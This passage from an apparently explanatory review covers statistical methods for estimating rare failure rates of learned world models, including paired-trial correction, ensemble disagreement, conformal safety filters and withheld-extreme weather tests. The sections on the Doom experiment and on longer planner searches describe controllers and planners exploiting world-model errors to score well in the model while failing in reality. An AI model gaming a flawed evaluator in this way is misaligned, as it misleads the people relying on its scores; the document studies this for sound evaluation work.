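The best choice of *q* would simulate only conditions that lead to failure, in proportion to their real frequency. Liu and colleagues point out that using it requires already knowing the failure probability, so they first build a rough surrogate to find the failure regions and then concentrate their sampling there. A poor choice of *q* can make the estimate unstable. In the example, a trip on bare tarmac has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected collision there would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million.

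Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trials needed, but it doesn't correct errors in the model. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 is icy and the model predicts a collision on 1 icy trip in 1,000, so the weighted estimate is 1 collision in a million trips. If 1 icy trip in 20 really ends in a collision, the true rate is 1 in 20,000. The weights also depend on knowing how common ice is. If it affects 1 trip in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, that error alone makes the estimate ten times too low. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to earlier work on driving, arguing that the real distribution of environments is hard to model and that this can bias the resulting guarantees.

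A learned model can be more useful for guiding sampling than for estimating frequencies directly. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a weather emulator on 100 years of output from a physics-based climate model. In 50,000 runs, the emulator alone gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. They then ran 400 simulations of the physics model in parallel and used the emulator's forecasts to decide which to duplicate and which to stop. The resulting frequencies matched the physics model's own for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, and took as little as about a hundredth of the usual computation. Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well the physics model represents real extremes.

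The same weighting can reduce the number of real trials. If 3,000 real trips on ice pass without a collision, the rule of three puts the collision probability on ice below 1 in 1,000. Since ice affects 1 trip in 1,000, icy collisions then add at most 1 in a million to the overall rate. However, the trips on bare roads still support only a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the collision rate there. The evaluator would need a separate reason, such as well-tested brakes and known grip, to believe the rate is lower. The evaluator would also need a way to stage the icy trips safely.

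### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large simulated sample if the tester reproduces each real trial in the model and compares the outcomes. Let F be the outcome of a real trial, G the model's prediction for the same trial, and G′ its prediction for an additional simulated trial. With *n* pairs and *k* additional simulated trials, the corrected estimate is

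(1/*k*) Σ βG′ + (1/*n*) Σ (F − βG).

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is a correction measured on the pairs. If the model is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels. Statisticians call this the method of control variates and choose β to minimize the sampling error. Setting β to 1 gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which was developed to combine a few reliable measurements with many machine-learning predictions.

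The method works well for common, harmless failures such as late delivery. Suppose the company reproduces 200 real trips in its model. The real vehicle is late on 24 of them, and the model predicts lateness on 16, including 14 of those 24. In 10,000 additional simulated trips, the vehicle is late 9 per cent of the time. The corrected estimate is 9 + (12 − 8) = 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of about 3.4 percentage points. The 200 real trips alone would give 12 per cent with a margin of 4.5 points, and matching the smaller margin would take about 350 real trips.

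The saving depends on the correlation ρ between real and predicted outcomes across the pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that, with the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × (1 − ρ² *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × Var(F).

As *k* grows, this approaches (1 − ρ²)Var(F)/*n*. Only more real trials or a better model can bring it any lower.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on driving data with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 additional simulated scenes were as informative as 807 real samples. For a four-legged robot tracking commanded speeds, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation added almost nothing to 200 pairs. Training a separate network on 50 of those pairs to predict the real outcome raised the correlation to 0.62, but those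 50 pairs could not then be used for the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm doing pick-and-place tasks with toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials and a physics-based simulator. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. When they restricted the second policy to three starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. They also tested up to 50,000 additional simulated trials, but the confidence interval stopped shrinking at the width set by the 60 pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a two-stage version of the same estimator for fine manipulation, with simulated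 scenes reconstructed from real ones.

Exact pairs are not always available. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulations, older policies and other platforms to predict the real outcome, then uses real trials to correct the average prediction. This reduced variance by up to 38.4 per cent on driving and robot-arm tasks. The auxiliary data can come from any source, but the real trials used in the correction must come from the conditions in which the machine will operate.

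Pairing may also help less when a learned world model must predict far ahead. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, compared 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks, using the original simulator in place of reality. They started each pair of policies from the same conditions, hoping that the model would make similar errors for both and that these would cancel. The model ranked the policies well, but over 500 steps the correlations between its errors averaged only 0.007 and 0.090. Matching the starting conditions changed the standard deviation by less than 3 per cent, because the policies soon led to different situations, where the model made different errors.

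### When no paired trial ends in failure

Collisions are too rare for the correction to work. Suppose the company reproduces all 30,000 real trips in its model. None of the real trips ended in a collision, and the model, at 1 in a million, most likely predicts none either. Every difference F − G is then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 1 in a million. A vehicle with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would have a 22 per cent chance of completing the same number of trips without a collision, and the estimate would then be the same.

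The usual calculation of the margin makes this worse because it estimates the correction's variance from the pairs, and 30,000 zeros have a variance of zero. The interval would therefore be as narrow as if the model had no bias. Badithela and colleagues warn about variance estimates from small samples for this reason and use intervals that remain valid for any number of trials. The upper bound of such an interval can't be lower than the one given by the rule of three. A true rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still produce 30,000 zeros slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, so a method that then reported a lower upper bound would be wrong too often to claim 95 per cent confidence.

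A single real collision that the model missed would raise the estimate from 1 to about 34 in a million. Over many repetitions, the corrected estimates average the true rate, but an evaluator has only one set of trips. The comparison of near misses described earlier has the same weakness when failures are rare. Zhao and colleagues, who presented it in 2025, acknowledge that a small real sample will generally contain no failures and may lead a tester to certify a simulator that is wrong in the same direction as the sample.

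An evaluator can pair real and simulated trials on an event more common than collisions, such as stopping within a metre of a pedestrian. This corrects the model's rate of close stops, but estimating the collision rate then requires extrapolating from near misses. The evaluator could instead collect the pairs in the dangerous conditions themselves, though no one would run those trials with real pedestrians. With 3,000 icy pairs and a true collision rate of 1 in 20 on ice, the evaluator would expect about 150 collisions, enough to measure the model's error well.

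### Updates, new routes and shared weather

All these calculations assume that the failure probability stays the same from trip to trip, but software updates can change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. If the company updates its vehicles every month, each version completes about 30,000 trips, so no version's record can support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The fleet will make 3 million trips in eight years, but with about a hundred different versions. Retraining the world model causes a similar problem, because pairs made with the old model don't measure the new one's errors.

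In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues defend assuming a constant failure rate as a first approximation if a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning keeps the overall failure rate low through every update. An emergency brake might do this on tarmac, but on ice the car would still skid. Extrapolating from past improvement is even harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues studied how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of testing, and concluded that such trends help with planning but can't support a safety claim.

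New routes change the failure probability even if the software stays the same. Suppose the company expands into a hillier district where ice affects 1 trip in 100. The old record contains about 30 icy trips without a collision, which puts the collision probability on ice below roughly 1 in 10. Icy trips alone could therefore cause up to 1 collision per 1,000 trips on the new routes, ten times the bound the company reported for the old routes.

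Weather also makes trips depend on one another. If ice comes in whole days, the fleet's 1,000 daily trips will nearly all be icy or nearly all be dry, and ice on 1 trip in 1,000 means about one icy day in 1,000. Suppose that 1 icy trip in 10 ends in a collision, so that the overall collision rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance of a month without a collision would be 5 per cent if trips were independent, but it is 97 per cent if ice comes in whole days, because most months contain no icy day. The company would have to drive for about 3,000 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an icy day.

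*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes other causes of clustered failures, such as a failure that corrupts the software's internal state and makes the next one more likely. It extends conservative Bayesian inference to an evaluator who doubts that trials are independent. Assuming independence is harmless in some cases and too optimistic in others. In some scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean record may mean only that the bad conditions haven't occurred yet.

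## Uncertainty estimates and consistency checks that need no failure data

If a vehicle has never braked hard on ice, counting collisions can't reveal the world model's errors there. An evaluator who can run the model can still look for other signs that its predictions are unreliable. Several models trained on the same log may predict different outcomes on icy streets, or a rollout may break a law of physics. These signs help show where a model shouldn't be trusted, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because it can be badly wrong without showing any of them.

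### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training brings their predictions close together where data are plentiful, but the predictions tend to diverge where there are no data to constrain them. Disagreement between the models can therefore serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The measure has to leave out randomness in the world. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step back or freeze, every model in a good ensemble predicts the same 50:50 odds, so the models are uncertain but don't disagree. One formula that makes this separation for K models is

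*u* = H(average of the K predictions) − average of the K values of H,

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. For a list of possible outcomes, H can be minus the logarithm of the sum of their squared probabilities, which gives 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for 50:50 odds. For the pedestrian, both terms are 0.69 and *u* is zero. If half the models are certain that the vehicle will stop on ice and half are certain that it will skid, the average is again 50:50, but each model's own H is zero, so *u* is 0.69.

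How the ensemble behaves on ice depends on what the cameras show and what the log contains. If ice looks unlike anything in the log, the models' predictions will probably differ. If it looks like wet tarmac and the log contains some skids, every model can learn to predict a small chance of skidding on such surfaces, so the predictions include the risk even though *u* stays low. If it looks like wet tarmac and the log contains no skids, all the models will confidently predict a safe stop.

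### Calibrating a threshold

An evaluator also has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set this limit using recorded trips held back from training. For each of 100 such trips, the evaluator finds the level that disagreement stays at or below for 95 per cent of the steps. The limit is the 96th smallest of these levels, since 0.95 × 101 rounds up to 96. A new trip from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying at or below the limit for at least 95 per cent of its steps.

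This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 101 trips is equally likely. The new trip is then no more likely than any other to have the highest disagreement. Rare failures tend to break this assumption. The held-out trips come mostly from careful drivers who slow down before ice, while the new trip may come from a planner that brakes hard on the ice. The assumption also fails if the evaluator chooses the new trip because it was icy.

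Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. An infinitely high threshold would also satisfy it, but would never detect anything. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit missed dangers instead, but this requires calibration data made up of dangerous actions, which an evaluator without failure data does not have. The method needs at least 49 dangerous actions to keep the miss rate below 2 per cent, and 999 to keep it below 1 in 1,000.

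### UNISafe and treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests whether disagreement can be used to prevent failures. Its system, UNISafe, is a safety filter, which checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. UNISafe's world model compresses camera images into a latent state *z* and predicts how *z* will change. Alongside this model, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, and compute *u* from these networks' predictions.

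The measure applies to the whole transition from a state and action to the next state. Checking only the predicted state would miss some errors, because a world model may replace an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the training data never covered, and the model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe.

A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative for a failure. UNISafe replaces this margin with

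*m* = min{ ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) },

where ε is the conformal threshold and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold. UNISafe then looks ahead by computing a safety value,

V(*z*) = min{ *m*, the highest V that any action can reach next }.

V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Seo and colleagues train a network to approximate V using rollouts in the world model. The filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a V above a small positive limit. Otherwise, the robot takes the action with the highest V. In an extended version, the robot halts if even that action exceeds the disagreement threshold.

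Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. They trained it on 1,000 trips that never entered the failure zone. Because the car's equations are known, they could compute which states were truly safe. UNISafe correctly classified 93 per cent of the safe states and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified less than half of the unsafe states.

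In this test, the failure zone was also the region without data, so treating unfamiliar states as unsafe was bound to work well. A second version had an obstacle in the middle of the map, and the data included 50 random trips that could hit it. UNISafe classified 5 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30 per cent for a filter that used only the failure classifier. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other filter.

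In the next task, a simulated robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained most of the filters on 3,000 safe and unsafe runs and tested them from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Failure classifier only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Disagreement only, trained on successful runs | 28% | 71% | 1% |
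| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total variance in place of *u* | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The variant that used total variance failed slightly less often, but only because it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The most relevant result for an evaluator without failure data comes from the filter trained on successful runs, which removed about a third of the failures. Adding known failures to the training data raised that to about half.

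Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. The training data were 720 runs, including 90 in which the tower fell. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the classifier-only filter. However, both filters had examples of falling towers to learn from. Seo and colleagues also warn that the prediction for a transition can be wrong even when the transition counts as familiar.

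### Adjusting to observed errors

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this weakness in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trips by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The positions and steering commands were probably all similar to those in the training data, and only their consequences had changed.

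Their own filter relies on an error it can observe. At each step the world model predicts the next latent state, and a moment later the encoder, the network that turns images into latent states, computes that state from the new image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The method keeps a radius *q* and aims for the error to exceed it on a fixed share α of steps. It does this through adaptive conformal inference, which sets *q* to the (1 − α*ₜ*) quantile of past errors and updates α*ₜ* after every step:

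α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − err),

where err is 1 if the error exceeded *q* and 0 otherwise. In one experiment α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each excess then lowers α*ₜ* by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. One excess cancels four steps without, so over time about one step in five exceeds the radius. The filter looks for the lowest safety value among all latent states within *q* of the predicted one, and bases its decision on that value.

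The long-run share holds even if conditions change, so this part of the method doesn't need exchangeability. However, Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to avoid overly pessimistic predictions, and setting the cap from held-out trajectories does require exchangeability. They acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption. The guarantee is also loose. With the settings above, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47 per cent of the steps in a 100-step task, and a single bad step can cause a collision.

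The method worked better in tests than the guarantee suggests. Cao and Bansal replayed failed runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many runs as the best competing filter. UNISafe did well when the arm made an unfamiliar move, suddenly jerking the tomato out. In a simulated task with similar disturbances to the model's timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled without finishing.

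The method can react only after an error begins to show. When the delivery vehicle brakes on ice at 5 metres per second, it takes half a second to get half a metre beyond its predicted position. With the pedestrian 6 metres ahead, the vehicle still has 3.6 metres to steer into the snowbank. If the pedestrian had stepped out 3 metres ahead, only 0.6 metres would remain. An evaluator also can't use this signal to clear the vehicle for ice in advance, because the error doesn't exist until the vehicle has braked there.

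*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a later filter that plans for bad outcomes before they appear. In one example, a robot serves a fried egg that may slide off the spatula or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath. The filter considers a set of possible next states around the model's prediction, leaves out implausible ones, and chooses the action with the best worst case. It uses conformal prediction to decide how large the set should be. In hardware tests, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The filter should help if the log contains both outcomes, so that the model predicts a spread, but a skid may well fall outside the set if the log contains no skids.

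### What the encoder discards

All these filters use the encoder's output instead of the camera image. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same latent state, any check that uses only the latent state and the action must give the same result for both. A better encoder can fix this if the encoder dropped the difference because it didn't help to predict ordinary events, but not if the sensors never recorded it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a pan's temperature, which an ordinary colour image doesn't record.

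Mootz and colleagues measure how much a given encoder mixes safe and unsafe transitions. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, because two images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 600 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 60 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell would then have to block at least those 600 to block every unsafe transition in the data.

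One study compared three encoders on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A block in the maze was visible to the camera but did not appear in the ball's position and speed readings. The researchers calibrated each safety filter to miss about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

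| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions missed where the block was the danger | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| The world model's, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% |

The world model's own encoder received images of the block but retained almost no information about it. The filter that used this encoder still met the 2 per cent target because it detected most collisions with walls, but it missed 15 per cent of the dangers that the block caused. The planner reached 72 per cent of its reachable goals when the filter used the separate encoder, against 39 per cent when it used the world model's own.

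These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration covers random actions, not those a planner would choose. The overlap also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cells. With half as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap rose to 52–54 per cent, and with twice as many it fell to 37 per cent.

Computing the overlap requires labelled unsafe transitions, but an evaluator can compare pairs of scenes without them. For the delivery vehicle, the evaluator would photograph the same street with and without ice and compare the latent states. In the maze, the world model's encoder placed the two scenes of a pair about 100,000 times closer together than scenes from different pairs. If the vehicle's encoder did the same with the icy and dry streets, no uncertainty estimate based on its latent states could respond to the ice. A large distance would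 show only that the latent states contain information about the ice, and the model could still predict the wrong stopping distance.

### Checks against known regularities

Some errors are visible in a rollout without any reference execution, because the rollout breaks a rule that the real world obeys. Conservation of energy implies that a vehicle braking on a level road can't speed up. Object permanence means that a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van still exists and has to come out somewhere or stay there. Symmetry gives a third test: if the evaluator mirrors the street from left to right, along with the steering commands, the predicted path should be mirrored too. (This is only approximate where the road slopes to one side or traffic rules affect how people move.)

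An evaluator can run such tests on thousands of simulated icy streets. A single clear violation proves that a rollout is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is right. The tarmac model from earlier sections would pass all three tests on ice, even though its stopping distance is 10 metres too short. Energy decreases as it should, the pedestrian stays in view, and the mirrored street gives the same stopping distance. A physical check could catch the error only if the evaluator knew how much grip the ice provides.

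Another test is whether different actions lead to different predictions. A model can produce convincing video while ignoring its action input, which makes it useless for choosing between braking and steering. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, test this by shuffling the recorded actions among different sequences and measuring how much the prediction error grows. If the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the normal error, they count the model as ignoring actions. On ten simulated tasks absent from their model's training data, the ratio was 1.12. After further training that included 50 runs of human play per task, it rose to 2.42.

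Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signs that need no labels. For the first, they turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure how far the result is from the original state. The second is how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of the calculation that produces it. The third is how much predictions vary between random seeds, although this variation can also come from randomness in the world itself. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so they divide by the amount of motion.

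Across 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks, each signal had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in magnitude. That is a strong result for checks that need no reference execution at run time. But the sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so the correlation doesn't establish that the signals work for rare failures. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether the findings carry over to larger models or real robots.

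### Agreement on a plausible but wrong rollout

Disagreement can even fall while a prediction gets worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of learning agents. On four simulated movement tasks, they ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's under the same actions. Position errors built up from both kinds of starting state. Disagreement among five networks started high from unfamiliar states but soon fell to normal levels, and it stayed low throughout from familiar ones.

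Berger and colleagues suggest, from visual evidence they describe as qualitative, that the rollouts drift towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, perhaps because a trained agent's data contain mostly successful behaviour. By contrast, when models that work directly with joint positions and speeds started from unfamiliar states, their rollouts became unstable and disagreement was high, so the error was easier to notice.

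On the icy street, a rollout might begin with some disagreement about the surface, which then falls as the rollout drifts towards the most common ending in the log, where the vehicle stops in front of the pedestrian. An evaluator should therefore record the highest disagreement along a rollout, not the last value or the average. UNISafe's safety value works similarly, since disagreement above the threshold at a single step makes it negative. But if the ice looks like wet tarmac, there may be no early disagreement to record.

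Adding more networks to the ensemble doesn't solve this, because they all learn from the same log, which is consistent with both the gritted town and the ungritted one. Checking each predicted state for plausibility has a similar limit. *MEND* (2026), a method for detecting and correcting errors in latent states, calls a rollout free of hallucination if every predicted state lies within the set allowed at that step. A rollout that shows the vehicle stopping on the icy street would look plausible in both towns but be right only in the gritted one.

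## Experiments with known environments and withheld extremes

An evaluator can't tell where a world model is accurate by studying the model alone. Video games and simulators provide the right answers to compare it with. Researchers can train a world model on part of what happens in a game or simulator, then run the game or simulator itself to see where the model's predictions fail. With historical records, they can leave the worst events out of training and use them to test the model.

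Some of these experiments let a planner search for actions that score well in the model, then carry out those actions in the original environment. Others withhold rare states from training and compare the model's predictions for those states with what happened. The delivery vehicle on ice combines both conditions, since its planner searches for actions that score well in a model that is missing data about ice.

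### The Doom experiment

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of a policy that exploited its world model. The fireball game mentioned earlier is a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A round lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and an average score above 750 over 100 rounds counts as solving the task.

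Their model had two networks trained on random play. One compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, and the other predicted the next list from the current one, the agent's move and a memory of earlier frames. They then trained a small policy, called the controller, entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and built new ones from those that survived longest.

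In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could read the model's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. This access made it easier to find moves that pushed the memory into states without fireballs.

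They addressed this by making the model more random. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next frame and samples from it, and a setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Near zero, it nearly always picks something close to the most likely outcome, so unlikely events almost never appear. Above 1, fireballs move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason.

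| Temperature during training | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost every round to the end in the model but did slightly worse in the game than random moves. At 1.15, it scored only 918 in the model but 1,092 in the game, well above the score needed to solve the task.

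Anyone choosing a controller by its score in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the game. Training can raise that score by making the controller better at dodging or better at exploiting the model's errors, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. More rollouts at 0.10 would not have closed the gap between the scores in the model and in the game.

Higher temperatures probably helped because a trick that depends on an exact response from the model stops working when the response is noisy. But Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find that a temperature of 1.15 worked best, and a delivery company can't endanger pedestrians to tune a setting. Noise also doesn't add information the model lacks, such as how far a vehicle slides on ice.

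### Longer searches in current world models

Planners can exploit current world models too. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three publicly released models on simulated tasks, such as moving through a door between two rooms or placing a cube with a robot arm. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that picture.

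One of the two planners Tian and colleagues tested uses the cross-entropy method, a common search procedure. In each round, it tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the best 30 and uses them to choose which sequences to try in the next round. The usual practice is to run all 30 rounds and then execute the final plan, but they executed the current plan in the simulator after every round.

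On one two-room task with 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. The longer search had collected more action sequences that the model overrated. When the simulator ran two candidates, the difference between them was about 85 per cent of the predicted difference after 10 rounds, but only 44 per cent after 20.

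Tian and colleagues measure exploitation by a planner's adversarial rate, the share of problems that it solves in some round but fails with its final plan. The rate was 52 per cent on this task. It was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and 8 per cent or less in the other six.

The models' outputs did little to show which plans would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on the two-room task and 0.55 on the cube task. Measures of how unfamiliar the prediction looked scored at most 0.63. The planner had chosen each plan because its predicted outcome closely resembled the goal, so the failing plans looked much like the successful ones.

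On the two-room task, the cause was a mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. Further training with corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 per cent. An auditor who checked only the held-out error would have missed this fault, which made the planner fail on half the problems it had solved.

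Tian and colleagues also found a repair that needs no corrected data. They trained a small network to infer the total action that would connect two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a penalty on disagreement among five models. It did not significantly improve the planners that already had low adversarial rates.

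The tarmac model would pass this check on ice, because its log links hard braking with a quick stop, so a predicted quick stop matches the planned braking. Replanning might not help either. The standard planner solved 88 per cent of the two-room problems when it used shorter searches and could make a second plan, but a vehicle already sliding towards a pedestrian may not have time to replan.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

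The clearest tests with withheld extremes come from weather forecasting, because weather records contain plenty of extremes to withhold. These experiments can show what a learned model predicts for events more extreme than any in its training data. However, AI weather models take no actions as input, and no planner searches them for a favourable outcome, so the experiments can't show how a planner would exploit the models' errors.

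Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers created artificial gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones from the 1979–2015 weather data used to train the model FourCastNet.

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly eliminates storms of Categories 3 to 5. Since this removed a quarter of the data, they also made a control set by removing a random quarter while keeping all the strong storms. Two further sets each left out strong storms from only one ocean basin.

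They trained five models on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which had central pressures below about 970 hectopascals.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms worldwide | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 |
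| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | In that basin, every storm strengthened and many passed 970 |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | In that basin, every storm strengthened and many passed 970 |

When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a Category 3 storm and gave no sign of the error. Yet they were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem.

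A check against physics would not have singled out the models trained without strong storms either. Sun and colleagues tested whether wind and pressure balanced as they should around a storm's centre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, they did not balance in forecasts from these models or from the models trained on all the data.

The results are more encouraging when strong storms were withheld from only one basin. A model trained without strong Western Pacific storms could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It forecast 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms about as well as the model trained on all the data, although it did worse overall.

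FourCastNet could learn from similar storms in another region, but not from weaker storms of the same type. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, below 988 hectopascals, but those form by a different physical process and did not help. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines transfer between regions using Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

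By analogy, a world model might learn about an icy street from skids on ice in another town, but not from slight slips on wet tarmac. Sun and colleagues tested only one weather model on one kind of extreme, though they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in a similar way.

### Newer models and record-breaking weather

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report better results for three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. These are probabilistic models, which produce many possible futures instead of one. Chalumeau and colleagues tested them on 178 cyclones (125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025), alongside the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF.

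FGN forecast storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for that comparison. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. However, FGN and the version of GenCast tested on the 2025 storms predicted peak winds that were too weak, even though their storms had a realistic structure. The relationship between wind and pressure in these storms was nearly as strong as in the reference data, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 compared with −0.88.

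These results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues, because the two studies withheld different things. Chalumeau and colleagues tested on later years and did not remove earlier storms of similar strength from training. They showed that newer models can forecast new examples of a rare event, but not that the same models could forecast storms of a strength absent from the training data.

More data on the rare event also seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained with an added database of cyclones. The model's intensity forecasts beat those of specialised physics-based models even though its input data are much coarser.

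Studies of record-breaking weather disagree about whether AI models or physics-based models do better. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others that favoured physics-based forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the scoring. The physics-based model in that paper predicts records much more often than the AI models, which tend to predict something like the average outcome. A test that includes only days when a record was broken counts the physics-based model's correct warnings but not its false alarms. Scores that penalise false alarms more than misses generally favour the AI models.

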